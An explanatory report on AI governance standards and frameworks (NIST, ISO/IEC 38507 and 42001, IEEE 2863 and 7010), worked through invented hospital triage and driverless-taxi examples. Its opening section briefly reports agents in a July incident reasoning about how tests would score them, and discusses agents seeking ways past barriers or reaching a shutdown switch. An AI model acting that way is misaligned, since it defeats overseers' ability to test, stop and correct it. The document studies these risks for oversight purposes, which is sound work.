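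Some of the practices would be familiar to a safety engineer. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails and check that the shutdown mechanism works before restarting an agent.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices are written for developers and neglect the outsiders whom agents harm. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the gap. Under the practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties and open a channel for their reports, but a company in Hugging Face's position also needs to know how to defend itself.

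He also criticises the lack of attention to the identities through which agents act. NIST deals with these separately in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which set out ten principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them: each agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide.

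### Measuring whether an agent is safe to stop

None of this guidance sets numerical thresholds for agents, but *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes some. An agent with an unsafe-action rate of 0.20 or more gets the lowest of five possible safety scores. An agent that scores below 0.80 for "confirmation-gating", presumably the share of sensitive actions for which it waits for approval, can get no more than the second-lowest score for human oversight.

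These cut-offs mark outright failure, so an agent can pass them and still be unfit for a long job. If the rate counts individual actions and 1% of them are unsafe, an agent has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of taking at least one unsafe action in a job of 100 actions. Raza and colleagues say their framework still needs testing in real deployments.

Interruptibility, or how reliably and quickly an agent reaches a safe state when told to stop, also needs a measure. A tester could interrupt the record agent at 1,000 random moments and check each time whether someone can locate and recover every record. If all 1,000 checks succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such interruptions would fail this check. This result is weak evidence about an agent that behaves differently under test, and some of the agents in the July incident reasoned at length about how the test would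 score them.

### Extend the old standards or write new ones?

Al-Refai and colleagues favour extending fail-safe standards to software agents. They propose a shared framework for agents in critical systems, modelled on the graded certification used for aircraft and cars, which requires more evidence as the risk rises. Existing documents give this view some support. As written, the scope of IEEE's unfinished P7009.1, on intervening when an autonomous system behaves anomalously, could cover agents, and the October practices build on NIST's established cybersecurity guidance.

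The argument for new standards is that the older ones leave gaps. Al-Refai and colleagues themselves point to a lack of standard tests, inadequate human oversight, and the absence of safety guarantees under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. NIST, NSA and CISA say that agents' unpredictability and ability to act on their own raise issues beyond established cybersecurity practice.

The basic fail-safe sequence still works for agents: detect a problem, choose a response, reach a safe state and hold it. The failure rates in IEC 61508 are harder to apply, because they describe hardware that breaks at random, and an agent looking for a way past a barrier is not a random failure. A company could still give a meaningful failure rate for the switch that revokes an agent's permissions, provided the agent can't reach the switch. New standards are most needed for agents that look for ways past barriers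 and for large groups of agents that can communicate.

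## What must an organisation do to govern its AI under these standards?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI clarified who may stop a test run and who may approve a restart. An organisation can settle these roles before anything goes wrong, and several documents explain how. IEEE 2863 and ISO/IEC 38507 are mainly for boards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the management system below the board, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework offers guidance on similar topics.

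In this invented example, a hospital buys triage software that uses a new patient's symptoms and vital signs to rate how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The emergency department sees 200 patients a day, ten of whom need a doctor at once. The software wrongly rates 2% of those urgent patients as routine, or 73 a year.

### Governing and managing

Governing an organisation means setting its direction and answering for the results. Managers plan and carry out the work. In the hospital, the trustees govern, while the chief executive and department heads manage.

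ISO/IEC 38507 (2022), a guide for governing bodies, leaves the choice of a particular AI system to management, within the board's guidance. The hospital's trustees would therefore decide whether software may rank patients at all, how much risk to accept, and what managers should report to them. Managers would choose the supplier of the triage system.

The board stays accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made with AI, and it can't delegate that accountability. If poor oversight or training lets something go wrong, its members may face a penalty, removal from office or legal action. ISO/IEC also warn boards not to shift responsibility onto the AI system or credit it with human qualities it doesn't have. Instructions and controls designed for people may fail when AI takes over a task. ISO/IEC give the example of the instruction "defer credit repayment until after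 the holidays", which is clear enough to a human colleague but too imprecise for an AI system to carry out correctly. A current language model would probably cope with that instruction, but the problem remains. For instance, a triage system that only reads a form can't notice that a patient is grey-faced and ignore the form, as an experienced nurse would.

ISO/IEC suggest that boards review four of their own activities:

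- **Direction:** the trustees could require a nurse to re-examine every patient whom the system rates as routine.
- **Oversight:** they could ask for the number of missed urgent patients every quarter.
- **Evaluation:** they could compare waiting times with the improvement they expected when they approved the purchase.
- **Reporting:** they could publish the results for patients and staff.

Boards should pay particular attention to when a system moves from presenting options to acting on them. The triage system might begin by suggesting a rating to a nurse, and someone could later change a setting so that it places patients directly in the queue. Under ISO/IEC 38507, that change should be a major consideration for the trustees, even though it may look like a small efficiency to a department head.

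The board may also have to find out which AI the organisation already uses. ISO/IEC note that AI is part of everyday tools such as internet search and route planning. A hospital that lists only the AI it has formally bought could overlook a doctor who pastes patient notes into a chatbot.

### The principles and processes in IEEE 2863

IEEE 2863 also begins with the governing body, but it gives more detail on putting principles into practice. It has 77 pages and costs about $102 from one retailer, whereas IEEE 7009 is free. IEEE's keywords for IEEE 2863 are the best public indication of its contents. They seem to list the principles first and then the processes, although IEEE doesn't label them that way.

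Fifteen of the keywords look like principles. Six concern people and society: privacy, well-being, non-discrimination, social balance, human oversight and care for the environment. Seven describe a good system: safety, security, effectiveness, controllability, transparency, explainability and trustworthiness. The other two, competency and accountability, seem to apply mainly to the people in charge.

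Eight keywords seem to name processes: auditing, incident response, ethics oversight, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), overseeing a system throughout its life, managing the value chain, finding and consulting stakeholders, and assessing intellectual property.

The approach seems to have changed during drafting. The earlier project description, which appears in the AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, listed "governance criteria" and advice on dealing with outside rules, such as regulations and professional codes. The summary of the approved document mentions neither, and IEEE now refers to principles for the board to prioritise. This wording gives boards more discretion, because they can weigh principles against each other instead of simply meeting or failing each criterion. It also makes their job harder,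 because they have to decide which of the fifteen principles matter most.

### When two principles conflict

The following conflict is invented, not one of IEEE's case studies. The hospital suspects that the triage system underrates patients who speak little of the local language, because they describe their symptoms in fewer words. To check for discrimination, it has to record each patient's language and later compare the system's rating with the diagnosis. But the hospital deletes triage records after 30 days to protect privacy.

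If a tenth of patients speak little of the language, about 30 of them arrive in urgent need each month. The system would miss 0.6 of them a month at the average miss rate of 2%, or 1.8 if the true rate for this group is 6%. One month of records is too little to tell those rates apart reliably, so the 30-day rule makes the test for discrimination almost useless. Over a year, the system would miss about 7 patients at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one, which is a much clearer difference.

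The hospital could use the processes in IEEE's keywords to reach a compromise. It could ask patients from this group what they would accept (stakeholder engagement). It could keep a separate file for a year with only the language, rating and diagnosis, and open it only to the people testing for bias (auditing). A committee could approve the arrangement and set a deletion date (ethics oversight). This would reduce privacy a little for a fixed period. The trustees should record the reason so that their successors can judge whether it still holds.

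### Setting up a management system under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that an auditor can check an organisation against. India adopted it unchanged, and the full text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard in March 2026, and national bodies had until September to adopt it, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The AI Act's quality-management requirement has a separate European standard.

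The standard has the same clause structure as ISO's management standards for quality and information security, so a hospital that already has a security management system can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

The hospital first works out its role, which affects which requirements apply and to what extent. It is a customer of the triage system, and the supplier is the developer. The hospital then identifies the people with a stake in the system, such as patients, nurses and regulators, and decides which of their requirements it will address. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue.

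It then defines in writing the scope of its management system, which can be the whole hospital or a single department. If the scope is only the emergency department, "top management" in the standard means the people who run that department, so the chief executive might have no formal part in the system.

Top management writes an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and commits it to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It gives someone the responsibility and authority to make sure the management system conforms to the standard, and assigns the same person or another to report on the system's performance. It also has to provide enough staff and money. The organisation sets objectives, measurable where practicable, and decides who is responsible for each, when they should finish and how to evaluate the results. For example, "halve the number of missed urgent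 patients by December" would be a better objective than "use AI responsibly".

These duties fall on top management or the organisation as a whole. The definitions and guidance mention the governing body, but the main clauses give it no duties. A hospital with a separate board could probably conform even if its trustees never discussed the triage system, which is a good reason to use ISO/IEC 38507 or IEEE 2863 as well.

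### Assessing risks and impacts

The hospital next sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It assesses the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and society, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with these criteria. The method must give comparable results when repeated.

Suppose the medical director sets a limit of five missed urgent patients a year. The system alone would miss 73. If nurses re-examine every "routine" patient within half an hour and catch 90% of the mistakes, about seven remain. To meet the limit, the nurses would have to catch at least 93%, or the medical director could raise the limit to eight. ISO/IEC 42001 allows either, because it requires the organisation to set its own criteria.

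The European Commission's objection that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation is only partly right. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the assessment to cover consequences for individuals and society. But the organisation identifies risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives and decides which are acceptable. For example, a hospital can choose whether to consider a patient's view of an acceptable miss rate.

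A separate AI system impact assessment focuses on people. It covers the system's deployment, its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and its effects on individuals, groups and society in the place where it is used. Foreseeable misuse includes a tired nurse accepting every rating without looking at the patient, or a patient learning to exaggerate chest pain to be seen sooner. The hospital must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to publish them. Another document, ISO/IEC 42005, covers such assessments.

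### Choosing controls

A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it, such as the nurses' second look. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy agrees with the patient-safety policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Nurses have a way to report concerns about the system |
| Resources | 5 | A list of the data, tools, computers and skills the system needs |
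| Impact assessment | 4 | The hospital keeps each assessment for a set period |
| Life cycle | 9 | The system logs events whenever it is in use |
| Data | 5 | Blood pressure readings meet a stated quality |
| Information for others | 4 | Patients and relatives can report harm |
| Use | 3 | Nobody uses it on children if the supplier designed it for adults |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | The contract states who corrects which errors |

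An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in the annex, even though the annex is normative and most of the controls use "shall". It decides which controls it needs to address its risks and compares them with the list to make sure it hasn't missed any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it needs and its reasons for including or excluding controls. Annex B gives advice on carrying out the controls, and the organisation can depart from that advice without explaining why.

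The hospital could reasonably exclude the controls on designing and developing AI, since it bought the triage system ready-made. If it later retrains the system on its own patients' data, that reason no longer applies and it has to revise the statement.

Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the risks that remain. In the hospital, the medical director would sign a document accepting, say, five missed urgent patients a year. The discomfort of signing is useful because it makes the director look closely at whether the nurses can really catch 93% of the mistakes.

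### Running, checking and correcting the system

The standard leaves most signatures to the organisation. The hospital might arrange them as follows:

| Step | Who signs | Record | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and policy | Chief executive | Written scope and AI policy | A planned date or a new law |
| Risk assessment | Head of emergency medicine | Risks, likelihoods and ratings | A planned date or a significant change |
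| Impact assessment | Patient-safety lead | Effects on patients, staff and the public | A planned date or a proposed significant change |
| Risk treatment | Medical director | Treatment plan, statement of applicability and accepted risks | A new risk or a control that doesn't work |
| Internal audit | Auditor from another department | Audit findings | The audit programme |
| Management review | Chief executive | Decisions on changes and improvements | A planned date |
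| Correction | Whoever is responsible for the failed requirement | The failure, the action taken and its result | A failure to meet a requirement |

An internal audit checks whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether it works in practice. The auditors must be impartial, so the head of emergency medicine shouldn't audit the emergency department. The hospital can hire an outside firm to do the internal audit.

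In the management review, top management considers audit results, monitoring data, earlier failures and external changes, and decides what to change. The organisation chooses the "planned intervals" for both audits and reviews. An annual review might suit software that sorts invoices, but the triage system could miss 73 urgent patients between annual reviews.

Suppose the supplier updates the triage software overnight in March without telling the hospital. The number of urgent patients missed rises from six a month to twelve, and a nurse reports it. The hospital first restores the old version and contacts the affected patients. It then looks for the cause and finds that the contract allows updates without notice, although the hospital's own rules require it to control suppliers' changes. It checks whether the same problem exists elsewhere and finds the same clause in its contract for X-ray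 software. It renegotiates both contracts, and three months later it checks that the suppliers are giving notice.

The table's two assessments have slightly different triggers. The hospital must repeat its risk assessment when a significant change is proposed or occurs, but the wording for the impact assessment mentions only changes "proposed to occur". Under a literal reading, an update that nobody at the hospital knew about in advance would require a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment, though a sensible hospital would repeat both.

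A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, so harm can occur without one. Even if the hospital had assessed and approved the update properly and followed every other procedure, more patients might have gone unnoticed. It would still have to monitor whether its controls work and consider corrective action if they don't. But someone who reviews only the list of nonconformities could miss the increase in unnoticed patients.

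### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 on instructions from Congress. It isn't specific to any industry. Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, summarise its four functions, which correspond roughly to parts of ISO/IEC 42001:

- **Govern** concerns the organisation's values, culture and tolerance for risk. The hospital's AI policy and risk limit belong here.
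- **Map** gathers information from the people involved to identify possible risks. The hospital would ask nurses how they use the ratings and patients what worries them.
- **Measure** covers methods for analysing and monitoring risks. Counting missed urgent patients is an example.
- **Manage** directs resources to the risks found. The hospital might pay for an extra nurse at night, when most mistakes happen.

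An organisation can adopt as much of the NIST framework as it likes, so the framework suits one that wants to start without building a whole management system. For the same reason, a customer learns little from a supplier's claim to follow it. A claim to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 is more specific, and the customer can ask to see the supplier's statement of applicability. The two can also be used together, and a note in ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to the NIST framework for a description of the different roles in an AI system's life.

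Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework gives the hospital a test for its triage system. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists five layers, in order: laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. Both documents belong to the second layer. A law might require an AI system to be fair and a standard might describe what that involves, but an assessor still needs an agreed procedure and a way of measuring fairness. Without these, two hospitals can follow the same standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

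### What a certificate covers

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is optional. *Spotlight on*, Standards Australia's guide to the Australian edition, explains that the standard does not cover the arrangements for certification. A separate document, ISO/IEC 42006, deals with the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

Standards Australia lists the records an organisation would typically keep: the policy and scope, risk and impact assessments, the treatment plan and statement of applicability, evidence of staff competence, monitoring data and event logs, audit reports, and the results of management reviews. An auditor could compare these records with what people do in practice, for example by asking a night nurse how to report a wrong rating.

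An auditor who checks only a sample will miss some problems. Suppose the hospital has 400 records of nurses re-examining patients, and 20 of them were filled in without anyone seeing the patient. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of picking none of the false ones. A false record may also look normal, so the auditor would need to compare each sampled record with the patient's notes.

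A certificate covers the management system and not the product, so a certified supplier's software could still miss 2% of urgent patients, or 10%, provided the supplier has assessed the risk, accepted it and kept the necessary records. The certificate might also cover only the supplier's invoicing software. A hospital should therefore ask for the certificate's exact scope, the statement of applicability, and the software's miss rate in hospitals with similar patients. The supplier may not want to share the statement of applicability, since the standard requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

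IEEE's CertifAIEd programme looks at the system more directly. It assesses the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, according to IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*. But IEEE describes the resulting mark as showing the organisation's "effort" to deliver a more trustworthy product, which is weaker than saying the product is safe. An unfinished project, P7999, would add auditable measures of how well an organisation oversees AI ethics throughout a system's life. These measures, which IEEE also intends to support certification, would likewise cover the organisation's procedures rather than the accuracy of any one product.

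### How many organisations do this?

In the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025*, 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among those already using AI and 30% among those that were not. These figures imply that nearly four-fifths of the sample already used AI. A sample with fewer AI users would have given a lower overall figure.

"Working on AI governance" can mean anything from a first meeting to a complete management system, so these percentages do not measure how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A useful count of certificates would also need their scopes, because a hundred certificates that each cover one small department involve much less AI than ten that cover entire companies.

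Principles are also easier to adopt than to carry out. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a survey of 130 executives by The Conference Board, a business research group. Many large companies had adopted formal AI principles and included AI in their risk oversight, but implementation was uneven, particularly on the wider effects on workers, the environment and regulation. The executives worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, so they were reporting partly on their own work. Any resulting bias probably made their companies look better than they were.

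### Too many committees

An organisation can respond to this advice by creating committees. IBM, for example, describes four core roles in its AI governance. One is a committee of senior leaders that helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance and oversees an AI Ethics Board. The board, drawn from several disciplines, reviews and decides on ethics policy and practice. This resembles the division between governing and managing, although both groups are inside the company and the description comes from IBM itself.

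ISO/IEC also suggest creating or strengthening subcommittees for risk, audit and ethics as one way to improve a board's oversight. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* (2026) warns that this can weaken oversight instead. It criticises a structure in which seven committees review a decision, because each may assume that the others have checked it carefully, and afterwards nobody can tell who was responsible. At worst, the committees produce large amounts of paperwork for show.

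Suppose one careful reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw in the triage system. Seven equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷). But if each relies on the other six and has only a 5% chance of spotting it, all seven would miss it 70% of the time (0.95⁷), which is worse than the 50% miss rate of one careful reviewer.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires clear roles and approval by designated managers. A small hospital could meet that with a few named people, since the standards don't require seven committees. ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't require a single person to answer for each AI system, but a hospital can add that rule by naming one doctor who must approve any change to the triage system and who can switch it off. Committees can advise that doctor, but their approval shouldn't replace the doctor's.

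### Does certification change outcomes?

Certified organisations may have fewer accidents than others even if certification prevents none. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, and they would probably have fewer accidents anyway. Researchers call this selection. To find the effect of certification, they have to compare how each group's accident rate changes over time.

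Suppose researchers count missed urgent patients per 10,000 arrivals in two groups of hospitals, before and after one group gains certificates. The figures are invented:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that gain certificates | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Hospitals that don't | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

In the "after" figures, the certified hospitals miss 3.5 fewer patients than the others, or 37% fewer. But they already missed 3.0 fewer beforehand. Both groups improved, perhaps because the software got better. The certified hospitals improved by 0.5 more, which is the most that certification can account for if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

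That condition may not hold. If a hospital applies for a certificate after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better whatever it does. A hospital might also hire a new medical director who applies for the certificate and retrains the nurses, in which case the training might have caused the improvement. Researchers can reduce these problems by matching hospitals with similar records over several earlier years. Better still, they could offer free help with certification to hospitals chosen by lottery, then compare all the hospitals that won with all those that lost.

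AI management systems are meant to make people report more problems, which makes it harder to judge from those reports whether the systems work. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls that let staff raise concerns and let outsiders report harm. Suppose a hospital has 100 serious triage errors a year and staff report 40 of them. After certification there are 90 errors, but staff now report 60% of them, or 54. Errors have fallen by 10%, while reported errors have risen by 35%. A researcher who relied on those reports would conclude that certification had made the hospital more dangerous.

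The survey figures above measure activity rather than harm, so they can't show whether certification works. Better data will be hard to collect as long as organisations report AI incidents in different ways. Agarwal and Nene found that most countries don't legally require such incidents to be reported and have no standard categories or systematic procedure for reporting them. One hospital might therefore record a missed patient as a software fault, while another records the same kind of case as a nursing error.

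A hospital can still measure its own results by having doctors check a random sample of patients whom the system rated as routine. It should start these checks before it applies for the certificate. The results don't depend on how willing staff are to report mistakes. At the invented miss rate, only about one "routine" patient in 950 is actually urgent, so a sample of 100 records would probably include no urgent patients. The hospital would need to check several thousand records each year to notice a real improvement.

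## How is a system's effect on human well-being assessed?

IEEE 7010 sets out a method for finding and measuring a system's wider effects on human well-being. For triage software, counting only the urgent patients it misses would not show whether nurses feel overruled, patients trust the hospital less, or someone loses a day's pay because of a longer wait. The scope statement in *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), a GlobalSpec catalogue entry, refers to metrics that help an organisation "proactively increase" well-being as well as safeguard it, so an assessor looks for benefits as well as harms.

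### Feeling good, judging life good and functioning well

According to Schiff and colleagues, the definition of well-being in IEEE 7010 covers the lasting physical, mental and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations, as well as their economic needs and a thriving natural environment. Under this definition, a factory control system that lets more waste into a river reduces well-being even if everyone downstream reports being happy.

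Assessors use both objective and subjective indicators. Objective indicators record conditions an outsider can observe, such as income, life expectancy or graduation rates. Subjective indicators come from asking people about their lives. The IEEE Global Initiative's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)* uses crime to explain why both matter. Recorded crime may fall while residents feel no safer, and a city that collects only one of these measures will misjudge the problem.

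Subjective well-being includes affect, life satisfaction and flourishing. Affect is how people feel, and one common questionnaire covers twelve feelings, including joy, fear and contentment. Life satisfaction is a judgement about life as a whole. Researchers often measure it with Cantril's ladder, an eleven-point scale on which people rate their life. Flourishing, which psychologists also call eudaimonia, means functioning well, with a purpose, good relationships and control over one's own affairs.

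The parts of well-being can change in different directions. Suppose an 80-year-old man who has given up driving starts using driverless taxis. He is nervous on every trip, so his affect gets slightly worse. But he sees his friends each week, rates his life more highly, and no longer depends on his daughter for lifts. A survey that measured only his affect would record the taxis as a harm.

Britain's Office for National Statistics covers all three parts of subjective well-being with four questions, about happiness, anxiety, life satisfaction and whether life feels worthwhile. A short set like this is practical for a company because customers are more likely to answer it than a long questionnaire.

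OECD guidelines published in 2013 help make questions about happiness and well-being comparable across surveys, but two people who both answer "7" may still mean different things. The Global Initiative's claim that the guidelines definitively settled whether happiness and well-being can be measured is therefore too strong. Schiff and colleagues are more careful and call well-being an "occasionally contested" subject.

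### The twelve domains

IEEE 7010 divides well-being into twelve domains. Schiff and colleagues name only eleven when they describe the method, but the full list in their recommendations includes the twelfth, satisfaction with life. The indicators in this table are invented examples for a driverless taxi service:

| Domain | What an assessor could measure |
|---|---|
| Affect | How anxious pedestrians feel |
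| Community | How often older residents see friends |
| Culture | How many people go to evening concerts |
| Economy | What households spend on transport |
| Education | How many students miss classes for lack of a lift |
| Environment | Fine dust in the air beside main roads |
| Government | Complaints about cameras inside the taxis |
| Health | Road injuries |
| Human settlements | How many homes have a bus stop nearby |
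| Psychological or mental well-being | Whether people who can't drive feel in control of their lives |
| Satisfaction with life | Where residents place themselves on Cantril's ladder |
| Work | What human taxi drivers earn per hour |

Complaints about cameras belong under government because that domain includes human rights. Other effects belong in several domains. For example, a taxi driver who loses his job may earn less, feel worse and rate his life lower, so an assessor who added up the domains would count the same loss three times.

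Some well-being measures combine everything into one number, such as Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, which gives nine domains equal weight. IEEE 7010 instead uses a dashboard that keeps the indicators separate. This makes it harder to rank two systems, but it shows harms that an average can hide. If a taxi service raised a city's health score by ten points and lowered its work score by ten, an equally weighted average would stay the same even though passengers had gained and drivers had lost.

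### Finding out who is affected

The well-being impact assessment has five activities. Suppose a company plans to run 500 driverless taxis in a city of 400,000 people. In the first activity, its staff begin with an internal analysis, in which they answer five questions:

1. **What is the system?** It is a fleet of electric taxis with no driver, which customers book by phone.
2. **What need does it meet?** It offers cheap travel at any hour, including for people who can't drive.
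3. **Who will use it, including people the company didn't intend?** Commuters and older people will, but parents may also send young children on their own.
4. **Who else might it affect?** Taxi drivers, cyclists, bus passengers and people who live near the depot might all notice a difference.
5. **How likely are good and bad effects, and what can the company do about them?** Bus companies may well cut quiet routes, for example, and the taxi company could offer cheap fares in those areas.

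The other two tasks in this activity are to engage with users and with everyone else the system might affect. The company could hold interviews or focus groups to ask people how they use the taxis or plan to, and what benefits and harms they experience or expect. This goes well beyond ordinary product testing. Schiff and colleagues say that a company selling AI to schools should expect to talk to students, teachers, parents and administrators. For a criminal justice product, the company should talk to government staff and to people who are themselves in the justice system.

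Internal analysis and interviews produce a list of possible effects, with some evidence for each. A taxi driver might point out in an interview that he earns most of his income on Saturday nights, so a company that studied only weekday traffic would underestimate the harm to him. The company may alternate between analysis and interviews several times as it learns more.

The company also chooses whom to interview, which is a weakness. Customers are easy to reach through the booking app, but someone who relies on a bus route that might close next year is harder to find and may not know that the taxis could affect her. An outside group, such as a pensioners' association, could help the company find people like her.

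### Building the dashboard

In the second activity, the company turns the list of possible effects into a dashboard of indicators. IEEE 7010 suggests sample indicators for each domain. For each indicator it chooses, the company should record the source, the domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes made to it.

Schiff and colleagues include a sample dashboard for automated vehicles. The four entries below are a separate illustration. They use one question from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and three indicators from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs):

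| Indicator | Source | Domain | Reason | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How anxious people felt yesterday, from 0 to 10 | ONS | Affect | Pedestrians may be nervous around cars with no driver | Add a question about crossing the road |
| Share of people with convenient access to public transport | SDG 11.2.1 | Human settlements | Bus companies may cut routes | Use figures for each neighbourhood |
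| Fine dust in city air | SDG 11.6.2 | Environment | Empty taxis add traffic and tyre dust | Measure beside the busiest taxi routes |
| Average hourly earnings of employees | SDG 8.5.1 | Work | Human drivers may lose customers | Include self-employed drivers and those who leave the trade |

The last adaptation matters because many taxi drivers work for themselves, so a figure for employees would leave them out. Surveying only current drivers would also miss those who had lost the most. The average earnings of the remaining drivers could rise if the worst-paid left first.

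Adapting an indicator makes its results harder to compare with published ones. For example, the Office for National Statistics asks its anxiety question across the United Kingdom, but a British company can compare its own results with the national figures only if it keeps the same wording. It is safer to ask the original question first and add new ones afterwards.

Many established indicators describe whole countries, but a product may affect far fewer people, and IEEE 7010 allows for this. Suppose 20,000 residents, or 5% of the city, use the taxis regularly, and each of them moves up by one point on Cantril's ladder. The city's average rises by only 0.05 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, the company would have to survey about 25,000 people before the launch and another 25,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance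 level. If it surveyed only regular users, 63 people each time would be enough.

The smaller survey is much cheaper, but it leaves out bus passengers and taxi drivers, so the company needs a separate sample of each group. The company also has to find future users before they start using the system. It could survey people who sign up early, though they may be younger or keener on technology than later customers.

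### Collecting the data

In the third activity, the company first writes a data collection plan that states what data it will collect, from whom, by what method, how often and over what period. The data can come from surveys, public statistics and records of how people use the product.

The company then collects baseline data from users, other people who may be affected, and a comparison group, such as people in a similar city without driverless taxis. After the launch, it repeats the measurements at the planned intervals.

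A company that starts late can still recover part of a baseline. Last year's air quality readings will probably still be available, for example, but the company can't go back and measure how anxious pedestrians felt at the time. *A New Paradigm for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Development* (Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier account of the approach, suggests starting with relevant data already collected by others, then designing new measurements after talking to the people involved.

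Measuring well-being can intrude on people. Possible data include mouse clicks, heart rates and facial expressions, all of which may be sensitive. The taxi company could use a camera to estimate passengers' moods from their faces throughout each trip, but some passengers would object to the camera more than to anything else about the taxi. Asking one optional question at the end of the trip would give less detail but be much less intrusive.

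IEEE 7010 refers users to protections such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but it isn't a data protection standard itself. The company therefore has to work out its legal duties separately, ideally before it writes the data collection plan.

### Changing the system and the assessment

The fourth activity is to analyse the data and improve the system. The company looks for trends over time, differences from the baseline and the comparison group, and unexpected uses. Booking records might show that hospital cleaners make most of the trips between four and five in the morning, before the buses start. Halting the fleet for software updates at that hour would then do more harm than the company would expect from the low number of trips.

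Suppose the average anxiety score among pedestrians near a school rises from 3.0 to 3.8 after the launch, while the score near a similar school in the comparison city stays at 3.0. Interviews suggest that parents can't tell whether a taxi has noticed their children. The company could add a light that shows when a taxi is giving way, lower the taxis' speed near schools or choose another route, and then measure anxiety again. It is harder to establish whether the taxis caused the rise, and IEEE 7010 acknowledges this difficulty.

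IEEE 7010 doesn't specify everything a company should do about the results, because that depends on the product and its effects. No list of remedies could suit both taxis and chatbots, but this leaves a company free to measure a harm carefully and then accept it. Organisations using ISO/IEC 42001 have to set criteria for acceptable risks, and the taxi company could do the same. For example, it could commit before the launch to changing the service if anxiety near any school rises by more than half a point.

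The fifth activity is iteration, which means repeating the assessment and improving how it works. The company might drop an indicator that never changes, interview a group it overlooked or survey people more often. But if it replaces all four indicators after the first year, it can't tell whether anything improved in the second. Keeping two or three fixed and experimenting with the rest would avoid this problem.

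Companies can also report the results inside and outside the organisation. External reporting is optional, so residents might never learn what their answers showed. A city that licenses the taxis could make publication a condition of the licence.

The annexes to IEEE 7010 describe how staff can fit the assessment into existing routines, such as the plan-do-check-act cycle that many companies use for quality management, instead of running it as a separate project. Each activity comes with checklists.

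### Forest restoration

In one published example, *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to software that chooses where to plant trees. Schiff and colleagues argue that companies adopt broad principles for AI but often don't know how to act on them. They note that most work on responsible AI concentrates on a few issues, above all bias and transparency.

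In the example, a company's AI system analyses images of land and predicts how much carbon new forest would absorb there. At first, the company wants to maximise a simple measure, such as the share of land covered by forest. An internal analysis then suggests that planting could also affect the variety of species, the local economy and the indigenous people who live off the land. The company takes these concerns to conservation groups, landowners, scientists, officials, local businesses and the indigenous communities.

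A check for bias might compare the system's errors on different types of land. A check for transparency might test whether the company can explain why the system chose a site. The system could pass both because its predictions about carbon would be accurate and easy to explain. But it could still recommend planting on land where people hunt and gather food, because it predicts only carbon.

Ignoring the people who use the land can also defeat the original aim. Suppose new forest could store 200 tonnes of carbon per hectare at site A and 180 at site B, so the system chooses A. If local families need that land and clear half the young trees, A stores only 100 tonnes per hectare. Schiff and colleagues warn that resistance from people nearby can cause delays and leave long-term carbon targets unmet.

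The assessment leads the company to consider new indicators, including three from the SDGs: the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases, economic losses from disasters as a share of world output, and the proportion of cities where residents participate directly in planning. The company could build some of these concerns into the system as extra targets or limits. It could also send the system's recommendations to a board of local representatives, which could reject a site for reasons that are hard to quantify.

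A real assessment would have to adapt these indicators considerably. A flood that does $10 million of damage could ruin a district, but the damage is only about 0.00001% of world output, so the company would have to compare the loss with the district's income. The planning indicator covers cities, not forests. None of the three indicators measures whether people can still hunt or gather food, although this was one of the original concerns.

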